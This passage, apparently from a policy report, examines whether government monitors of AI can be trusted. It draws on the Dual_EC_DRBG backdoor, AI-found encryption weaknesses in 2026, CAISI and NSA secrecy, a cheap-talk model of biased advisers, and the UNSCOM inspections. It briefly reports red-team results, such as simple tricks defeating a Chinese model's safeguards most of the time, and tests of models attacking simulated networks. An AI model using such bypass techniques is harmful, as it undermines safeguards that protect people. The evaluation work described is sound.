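The 2007 talk showed that a back door was possible. The disclosures added evidence of a motive and a budget, and signs that the NSA had controlled the text. This evidence falls slightly short of proof, because the Times described the key memos without publishing them and nobody outside the agency has shown that it holds d. The NSA has admitted to a mistake but not to a back door. Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, wrote in 2015 that the failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 talk was "regrettable".

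In 2012 someone else exploited the same design by altering the software in Juniper Networks' firewalls, which used the generator, to replace Juniper's own constant with a different one. Juniper found the change only in 2015. An intruder who knew the matching d could have decrypted private traffic through those firewalls. The NSA may have expected that only it could use the weakness, but it had helped to spread a design that others could exploit by changing a single number.

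### NIST's outside reviewers

NIST advised against using the generator within days of the September reports, and in April 2014 it moved to drop it from the standard. NIST's advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked seven outside experts to examine how the agency makes cryptographic standards. They included Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, and the computer scientist Edward Felten.

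The board's July 2014 report said NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it, and urged NIST to hire more cryptographers for this purpose. It also recommended developing standards openly, through public competitions where possible, and reviewing the requirement to consult the NSA wherever it hindered NIST's independence. The report did not recommend cutting NIST's ties with the NSA.

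These were sensible responses. A NIST cryptographer had asked the right question in 2004, but NIST accepted a non-answer from the NSA, which had far more expertise. The recommendation on open competitions also matters in 2026, because NIST chose its new standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, through a long public contest in which researchers from many countries attacked one another's designs. Some distrust remained and helped defeat two NSA-designed ciphers in an international vote.

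### Weaknesses found by unreleased models

In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and can't be removed by patching a single program, so users have to move to different algorithms. The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

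Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, so outside experts have to infer them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, compared the methods the NSA told operators to drop with those it still allowed. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He thinks RSA and a larger curve might do as stopgaps. If he is right, the weakness involves the same kind of mathematics as Dual_EC_DRBG, but it would affect ordinary uses of the curves, and nobody would need to have planted it.

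"Broken" can mean several things. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), written two days before the government's warning, pointed out that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real traffic. An attack a thousand times faster than expected may still be too slow to use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidance, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

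### From the summer to 8 December

The table lists the main events of 2026. "Confirmed" means a named organisation has said so publicly or published the document. "Reported" means the claim is based on journalists' accounts, mostly from anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the administration begin private talks about the models' progress in cryptography | Reported |
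| October | Anthropic puts such research on hold | Reported, from one source |
| 27 October | NIST publishes a timetable that ends the use of older public-key encryption after 2035 | Confirmed |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards | Confirmed |
| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum encryption; eight technology companies support it | Confirmed |
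| 3 December | NIST tells organisations to speed up their move | Confirmed |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | Confirmed |
| 6 December | Axios reports that the administration asked for a pause; Reuters reports that the NSA is considering permanent rules | Reported |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing down advances in technology | The denial is confirmed, but its scope is disputed |

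The NSA addressed its notice of 2 December to operators of classified and military systems. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a parallel statement for a wider audience. It warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption currently in use, but said these were not "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

No official has confirmed the request for a pause. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to stop, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The Reuters report carried by Geo News cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. The joint statement partly supports this, since both companies say in it that they are adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, so that the models don't help develop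 new attacks on widely used encryption. But they don't say that the government asked them to, and they defend the testing that led to the discoveries as "best practice in cryptography".

The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the specific request, as DiMolfetta noted. It described its work with the companies as ensuring that technology "can be developed at full speed with confidence" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). That description is hard to reconcile with a pause of several weeks, unless the agency didn't mean to include code-breaking research.

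The proposed rules would last longer than a pause. Besides the first look at significant code-breaking results, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The first look has a precedent. Around 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, worried about academic research on codes. In 1981 a panel of scholars agreed to a voluntary system in which authors could send the agency their papers before publication. Open research on cryptography flourished anyway. AI companies that depend on the government for contracts and release decisions would find it harder to decline such a review than university professors did.

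### Protecting the public or keeping an advantage

There is a good defensive reason for secrecy. Replacing encryption takes years, and publishing an attack method before that work is done would expose every system still using the old kind. Adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA's notice warned, and the companies' findings would be worth stealing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. His company needs the government's goodwill, but the case for secrecy doesn't depend on his support.

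The less flattering explanation is that the NSA wants to use the weaknesses, or whatever the models find next, before its targets change their encryption. It also stores foreign traffic. A pause in public research would keep its rivals and targets from learning what American models can do, while the agency's own mathematicians kept working.

The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| | Protecting the public | Keeping an advantage | What is known |
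|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | Ends at a date or stage in the replacement of old encryption | Open-ended, or becomes permanent | No published end date; permanent rules under consideration |
| Who is told | Everyone who must make repairs, including civilian agencies and foreign allies | A few intelligence staff and the companies that already know | CISA, British officials and some technology companies know at least part of it |
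| Urging replacement | Early and to everyone | Late, vaguely or only for the government's own systems | Strong public push, without naming the affected algorithms |
| Checks by outside cryptographers | Allowed in confidence, then in public | Blocked or controlled by the agency | Outsiders have no published findings to check; clearances proposed |

#### How long, and who knew

Outsiders cannot measure the delay because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly. The private talks began in the summer but may have started before anyone had found a specific weakness.

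The secrecy may have undermined civilian planning. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's timetable for civilian users to replace their encryption. The review board approved the report on 21 October. It allowed older public-key methods until the end of 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) called it urgent to re-evaluate such projections. VandeHei reports that the companies had told CAISI, which is part of NIST, about their progress, but it isn't clear when, or whether Moody, Perlner and colleagues had heard. NIST could have withheld the information from civilians deliberately or simply failed to pass on a secret. Either way, an organisation that planned its budget in November would have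 used dates that the NSA probably knew were too late.

Some people outside the intelligence agencies also knew, which favours the protective explanation. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it has much the same mix of interests as the NSA. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, also knew and does not have that mix of interests.

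#### The push to replace old encryption

The public push is the best evidence against the second explanation. An agency that wants to read its targets' messages does not usually urge the world to adopt stronger encryption, since foreign governments can follow that advice as well as hospitals. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The NSA is also moving American classified systems to post-quantum encryption, so a hidden weakness in that encryption would endanger its own government's secrets.

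Two companies already knew the secret and rumours were circulating by the end of November, which somewhat weakens the evidence. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also points to an existing deadline of 1 January for national security systems, so some of the pressure to replace old encryption would have come without the discoveries.

#### Whether outsiders may check

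The evidence on outside checks points the other way. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Christopher Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, cryptographers who know about the findings are sworn to secrecy. He also notes that NIST's statement names no algorithms and seems to address only Anthropic's published research, which leaves the NSA as the most useful source of technical information. The 2014 reviewers wanted NIST to be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself. NIST may have done so privately in this case, but the public cannot tell.

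Anthropic published its work on the mathematics of the new standards on 30 November, well after its reported pause had begun, which complicates the charge of suppression. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside experts, judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The pause may therefore have been narrower than some accounts imply, or Anthropic may have finished the research earlier. The difference matters because the public is about to depend on the new standards, and an agency intent on protecting people would want the best models to keep attacking those standards.

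Critics also doubt that the restrictions can work. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the joint statement cites, argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, contends that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. That would be about two-thirds of the lead, if a lead in general ability carries over to cryptography. These are strong objections to the policy, but they don't show that its motives are selfish, because a sincere attempt to protect the public could fail in the same way.

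#### Adding up the evidence

Rough numbers help to show which fact matters most. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that the public push is three times as likely, and the wide circle of briefings twice as likely, if the NSA is protecting the public. Suppose also that the limits on outside checks are three times as likely if it is guarding an advantage, and that the length of the delay doesn't yet favour either explanation. The odds are then 3 × 2 ÷ 3, or 2 to 1 in favour of protection, a probability of about 67%.

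If the agency could not have kept the secret, though, the public push would be about equally likely under both explanations, and the odds of protection would fall to 2 to 3, or about 40%. These figures are guesses, and the facts are not fully independent. But the answer depends on whether the NSA could have stayed silent. It probably could have for at least a few more weeks, since VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected, and this modestly favours protection.

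That verdict covers the weaknesses already found, but the proposed first look would give the agency much more choice over future ones. If it saw each new result before NIST or the makers of the affected software, and had no deadline for passing the result on, it could decide privately what to reveal. Protection is a poor explanation for this proposal, because defenders could receive the same result on the same day under the same secrecy.

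### Did the NSA already know?

The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", so the NSA may have found them first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that it did. In 2015 the agency omitted 256-bit curves from its published list of encryption methods approved for information up to top secret. The December guidance still accepts the methods on that list as a temporary fallback. If the NSA knew of a practical attack in 2015, it could have been decrypting selected traffic from popular browsers and messaging services for a decade.

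The match is suggestive, but ordinary caution could also explain it. Larger curves have always offered a bigger margin of safety, so an agency protecting secrets for decades would prefer them even if it knew of no attack. Almost any partial break of smaller curves would also make a cautious choice in 2015 look like foreknowledge. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against Wang's theory, though an allied intelligence agency might not know the NSA's best secrets or might not admit to knowing them.

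### What Dual_EC_DRBG proves about 2026

After the earlier case, it is unreasonable to assume that the NSA would never leave the public with weak encryption. The best available evidence suggests that it promoted a standard it could break while it was officially responsible for protecting American systems. NIST, the civilian body that should have stopped this, gave in to the NSA. Assurances that rest only on the NSA's word therefore deserve little weight.

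The 2006 case can't establish the agency's motive in 2026, because the incentives are different. A weakness that depends on a secret number looks safe to keep because nobody else has the number, but anyone with a good enough model, including China, can exploit a weakness in the mathematics. American banks and government contractors also use the affected encryption. The people in charge have changed too, and the agency is now urging users to abandon the weak encryption, whereas in 2006 it was promoting weak encryption.

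An older case may be a closer match. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, with the NSA's involvement. IBM's team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the cipher to resist it. The NSA asked the company to keep the technique secret, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. The agency also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, which made it easier for an organisation with enough computing power to try every key. The NSA helped to give the public a cipher that resisted the best attacks then known, while keeping a lead of some 15 years in breaking other people's ciphers. Both explanations could hold in 2026 in the same way. The push for new encryption could protect the public from the weaknesses already found, while the first look could give the agency an advantage with the next ones.

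## Secrecy and whether others believe the monitor

A monitor can be honest and accurate and still do little good if other people have no reason to believe it. People can also have reason to believe a monitor that is dishonest or wrong, as when software companies relied on Dual_EC_DRBG for years because NIST had approved it. Even if the NSA's tests of AI models are honest and excellent, outsiders can't tell, because they can see the agency's interest in the result but not its evidence.

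Developers and the public need different evidence to trust the monitor. Developers know their own models well and can often judge whether the monitor's verdict is accurate, but they can't see what happens to a model while the government has it. They need assurance that nobody copies it or lends it to a hacking unit. The public, including hospitals and power companies, needs conclusions it can act on and some reason to think that nobody is withholding worse ones.

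Allied governments have to decide whether to let American models into their ministries, and they know that the NSA has spied on allies. Rivals such as China will assume that any American statement is self-serving, so they need evidence they can check without trusting the United States.

### What an interested adviser can get across

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can tell someone who knows that the expert has a stake in the decision. Applied to AI testing, their best-known example works like this:

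1. A model's danger is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The monitor knows *t* and the public doesn't.
2. The monitor sends the public a message. Sending it costs nothing, and nobody can check it.
3. The public chooses a level of precaution, *y*. Its loss is (*y* − *t*)², so it wants the precautions to match the danger.
4. The monitor's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². It wants precautions that are higher by *b*, its bias, and everyone knows this.

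A monitor that wants others to avoid powerful models has a positive bias. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the true danger is 0.5. If the public believed exact figures, the monitor would report 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the monitor would start reporting 0.7, and before long the public could learn nothing from exact figures.

Vague messages work better, because a monitor that wants to exaggerate has to overstate the danger by a whole category. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", with the cut at *c*. The public responds to "low" with the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The arrangement is stable if a monitor that sees a danger of exactly *c* is indifferent between the two words. The response it wants from the public, *c* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the public's two responses, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. When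 *b* is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3.

With more messages, the same reasoning makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. For *N* messages these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1 because they have to fit between 0 and 1 with some room left over. The most messages that can carry information is the largest whole number *N* that meets this condition.

| Bias *b* | Most messages | Where the cuts fall | Public's average squared error, compared with no advice |
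|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

If the monitor sends the same message whatever it knows, the public learns nothing. This happens at a bias of 0.25, even though both sides agree that more dangerous models need more precautions.

The monitor suffers from this too. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the monitor could commit to reporting the exact truth and be believed. An agency that wants the public to heed its warnings therefore has a selfish reason to accept outside checks.

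The model also explains why people give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. If a monitor has a bias of 0.1 toward making the public worry more, "low" means the danger is between 0 and 0.3, while "high" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1. If the monitor instead wants the public to worry less, the dividing line moves to 0.7 and "high" is the more precise word. Since the NSA has reasons to overstate the danger in some decisions and understate it in others, outsiders may not know which of its words to discount.

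Crawford and Sobel leave out evidence that the public can verify. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that such evidence can change the result completely. If people know that an expert has proof and could show it, they treat silence as bad news, so the expert does best to reveal almost everything. Classification breaks this mechanism because the public can't tell whether an agency that says nothing about a model is hiding something bad or just obeying the rules.

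A monitor that expects to give advice for decades may tell the truth now so that people believe it later. But it can build that reputation only if people can find out whether its earlier advice was right, and they seldom can when the results stay secret. Sobel later showed that an adviser with hostile aims may also tell the truth for a long time and lie only when the stakes are high enough.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

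The civilian testing body, CAISI, used to publish evidence that outsiders could check. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it published results of tests that it and its British counterpart had run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later evaluated Chinese models, reporting on DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026. Between those two reports, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

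On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause publication of such reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the account. CAISI could still test models and share its results inside the government.

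The Journal's sources attributed the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The administration did not explain the halt publicly. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that an administration spokeswoman called putting Trump's AI agenda into effect "a whole-of-government effort", and that the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about why the order gave CAISI no role.

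Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the President's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked for it to work with CAISI, with CAISI's research published "to the extent possible". His case was partly commercial. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies that build tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

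Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, made a broader criticism in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). She complained that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, no role. Researchers and smaller companies can't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure won't see the results. She contrasted this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can review the record.

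The comparison with cars is limited, because publishing a crash test doesn't help anyone cause crashes. But Hickok's prediction that freedom-of-information requests would not reveal the criteria has proved fairly accurate. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records of the testing framework, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) described this as a very partial disclosure in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

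### Publication resumes, mostly about Chinese models

CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks. On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Budd had mentioned this kind of model, but there is no public evidence that his letter prompted the release. On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 17 September CAISI reported on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

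It has also returned to publishing guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments until February on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

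ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore goes too far when it reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The statement does fit American models, since NIST's publication list showed no assessments of them after the halt, as of early December.

That list also includes no report devoted to an American model between June 2025, when the institute became CAISI, and the halt. The centre had apparently begun publishing about foreign models but not domestic ones a year before the order gave the NSA its role, so military control can't fully explain the silence. CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary, and a developer might not sign if it expected CAISI to publish its bad results.

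American models do appear in the new reports as yardsticks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its cyber ability level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. The July comparison with Kimi K3 is less specific. The text of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the best American results only as averages, without naming the models:

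| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American or other leading models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 | 20 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, with good reason, to measure the models' full ability. As a result, readers learn how readily Kimi K3 helps with an attack but nothing about how well the American safeguards work.

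These reports may all be accurate, but a foreign buyer could still notice that the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American sales, publishes the weaknesses of foreign competitors. The buyer can check the published reports, but not any findings about American models that CAISI left unpublished.

There are other reasons to doubt CAISI's independence, and they suggest that a civilian monitor with no offensive mission can also have trouble being believed. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften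 findings to suit the industry. Others hope that the connection will bring more money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Methods, scores and conclusions

The most serious argument for secrecy is that public benchmarks help adversaries. Its strength depends on which part of a test the government would publish.

The case for secrecy is strongest for methods, meaning the tasks and their solutions. Hickok accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But testers don't need to keep every task secret. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Anyone with the skill and computing power can run it and check the results.

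Testers can also describe a secret task without giving it away. The Kimi K3 assessment describes a simulated network of about 20 machines, with no active defenders and a deliberate way in, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. These details help readers judge how much a success there means for a real company, and they are of practically no use to an attacker.

There is less reason to keep a model's scores secret once it has been released, because several organisations can measure it and publish what they find. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A foreign intelligence service can run its own tests on a released model, so hiding the score would hinder only those who can't, such as hospitals.

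Secrecy matters more for an unreleased model. Foreign spies could use a high score to decide which model to steal, and a detailed breakdown to learn what it is best at. This justifies keeping the score secret until the model's release, but hardly for longer.

Secrecy is usually hardest to justify for an assessment's conclusions. The Kimi K3 assessment concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. An attacker with the model could soon discover this, but the operator of a small network might not find out until it was too late. December's encryption weaknesses are an exception, because naming the affected algorithm could show rivals where to look.

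The argument justifies classifying tasks that are based on the NSA's own techniques and delaying some results, but not the June halt, which also stopped reports on Chinese models that anyone could download. The administration seems to have accepted this when it let CAISI resume those reports in July.

### Two ciphers that nobody had broken

If having both offensive and defensive missions makes others trust an agency less, the effect should show when foreign experts decide whether to accept its work. They had to do so with Simon and Speck, two ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for devices with little computing power, such as sensors. The American delegation proposed them to the committee on security techniques that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

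Delegates from several countries resisted, among them experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, as Reuters reported in September 2017. They raised several objections:

- **The NSA's record.** After the Snowden disclosures, delegates brought up Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers."
- **Missing explanations.** The NSA had published the ciphers without a full account of why it designed them as it did. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, later said that it had refused to answer some technical questions.
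- **Weak versions.** The two families included variants with short keys, which are easier to break by trying every key.

The NSA published notes on the design in 2017 and dropped all but the strongest versions. In April 2018 the committee rejected those too. By then academics had attacked the ciphers for nearly five years and had broken only cut-down versions. Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, designed a replacement a few months later.

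The case supports the claim that dual roles reduce trust, because experts rejected ciphers in which they could find no serious fault. But the agency had also been through a recent scandal and was reluctant to answer questions, so the vote doesn't show how much its two missions mattered. The history of SHA-2 suggests that the missions alone would not have led to rejection. The NSA designed this family of functions, which software uses to detect tampering with data, and published it in 2001. It is still a standard part of internet security around the world. Apparently, an agency with two missions can keep people's trust until evidence of abuse appears, but then has great difficulty regaining it.

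The rejection was also only partial, since another ISO committee approved both ciphers for radio identification tags in the same year. The first committee lost little by refusing them, because its standard already included other ciphers for small devices.

A foreign government's experts would have much less reason to accept an NSA verdict based on classified tests of an AI model than the ISO delegates had to accept Simon and Speck. Foreign cryptographers had the complete designs of the ciphers and years to study them, whereas experts outside the US would have neither the test tasks nor the scores, and probably not the model.

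However, the harm from wrongly believing a monitor depends on what it says. Anyone who used a cipher with a hidden weakness would have exposed their secrets, whereas a government that heeds a false warning about a model loses some time and money. Distrust should therefore do the most damage when the NSA offers reassurance, such as saying that an American model is safe for a foreign ministry to use. Others may still heed its warnings, as technology companies did in December when they backed its call to replace old encryption.

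### Inspectors and eavesdroppers in Iraq

International inspectors have to convince governments that regard one another as enemies. The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, is the best-known example of an inspectorate that an intelligence agency used for its own purposes. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

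Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors needed intelligence to find them. From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM teams listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi units they suspected of moving material ahead of inspections. This was arguably part of their job, but the same organisations also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped to find weapons could also help to locate him.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had taken over much of this eavesdropping and had withheld some of the results from UNSCOM. In March Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence technicians had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites, and had used it for three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying.

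The commission's work was largely accurate. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered a biological programme that Iraq had denied. Most of its inspectors were probably honest, and many knew nothing of the hidden equipment. But the commission did not survive once governments had good reason to think its access served American intelligence.

The spying was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British bombing. But the disclosures made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, since Russia, France and China wanted a new body.

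The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. Its inspectors worked for the UN, which paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, and they could not take instructions from their own governments. Under Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led it, UNMOVIC accepted information from governments about suspected sites but gave them no intelligence in return. Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that the new rules sacrificed experience, because the people who knew most about weapons often worked for defence ministries.

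UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An American-led search with far more people confirmed this after the invasion. The new staffing rules had removed the main ground for calling the inspectors American agents, but the US government still went to war without accepting their findings. The rules were also not enough to get the inspectors into Iraq, which let them in under threat of invasion.

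An international agreement to limit dangerous AI might need inspectors in data centres. They could see how many chips a company has and how it guards them, and perhaps see the files that make up a model. Copying such a file would be easier than hiding a listening post in Baghdad, and the file might be worth more. China would have good reason to refuse inspectors on loan from the NSA, and American companies would refuse inspectors from China's Ministry of State Security.

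UNSCOM also shows that a separate organisation may not be enough. The commission had no offensive mission and did not belong to any intelligence agency, but governments paid its inspectors, and its equipment came from a state with its own interest in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would need to employ its own staff and let the host country examine any equipment they brought. It would also have to refuse to trade what it learned for intelligence, even when an agency offered something useful. Like UNMOVIC, it would lose some expertise as a result, since many of the best hackers work for intelligence agencies.

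### How allies see American testing

There is little public evidence on how allies regard the NSA's classified tests. Two weeks after the order, Hickok predicted that few foreign governments would trust the agency to certify AI systems for them, and that the arrangement would encourage allies to buy models elsewhere. This is an informed opinion, but no survey or government statement supports it. No allied government is publicly known to have accepted or rejected an NSA verdict on a model.

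Allies are testing models for themselves. Britain's AISI has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023, and it worked with the civilian CAISI to assess Kimi K3. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, six weeks after CAISI's. The institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

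This may have nothing to do with distrust, since a country that wants its own experts has to give them something to test, and both institutes existed long before the NSA's new role. But their work lets outsiders check the American results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) added a third set of tests, from Anthropic, which found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, so readers don't have to take the word of Anthropic or of either government.

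Allies can't test an unreleased American model unless the developer lets them. They may get private briefings instead, as Britain did on the encryption weaknesses. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the members share secrets that they withhold from other friendly countries. Germany and Japan are not members, and their experts were among those who opposed Simon and Speck. If the NSA told the German and Japanese governments that a new American model was safe to use, they would probably have to take its word or wait until they could test the model themselves.

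## Moving the monitor out of the military

Structural separation means placing the monitor in an organisation that has no offensive mission and does not answer to one that has. A German ministry weighing an American verdict on an AI model would then have one less reason to doubt it, because the testers would gain nothing from hacking. An organisation chart can make a monitor look more separate than it is, so it helps to ask four questions about any design:

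- Who employs the testers? The employer controls their pay and promotion, and so affects what they put effort into.
- Who decides on the result? Independent testers may have no say in whether a model counts as dangerous.
- Who sees the evidence? A civilian chief who gets only a summary depends on whoever wrote it, and test results that also go to a hacking unit can still help it attack.
- Who can overrule the decision?

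No government monitor is completely separate from the government's hackers, because a president or prime minister is in charge of both. Designs differ in how far up the two chains of command meet. Under Executive Order 14409, they meet at the NSA's director, who designates models and also runs the hackers. CAISI's chain and the NSA's meet only at the president. An official would find it harder to bury a warning if the chains met high up, because the request would have to pass between departments and more people would learn of it.

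### Civilians in charge of the bomb

After the Second World War the United States took its nuclear programme away from the army, which had built the first atomic bombs. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on a new governing commission. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against the bill. In August 1946 President Truman signed a different act, which put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

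Civilians employed the scientists and made the decisions, but the armed forces kept a formal role through a Military Liaison Committee. The act required the committee and the commission to keep each other fully informed, so officers saw the evidence. If the committee objected to one of the commission's decisions, the war and navy secretaries could take the matter to the president, who alone could settle the dispute. When the armed forces asked for custody of the finished bombs in 1948, Truman refused, although they gradually got it during the 1950s.

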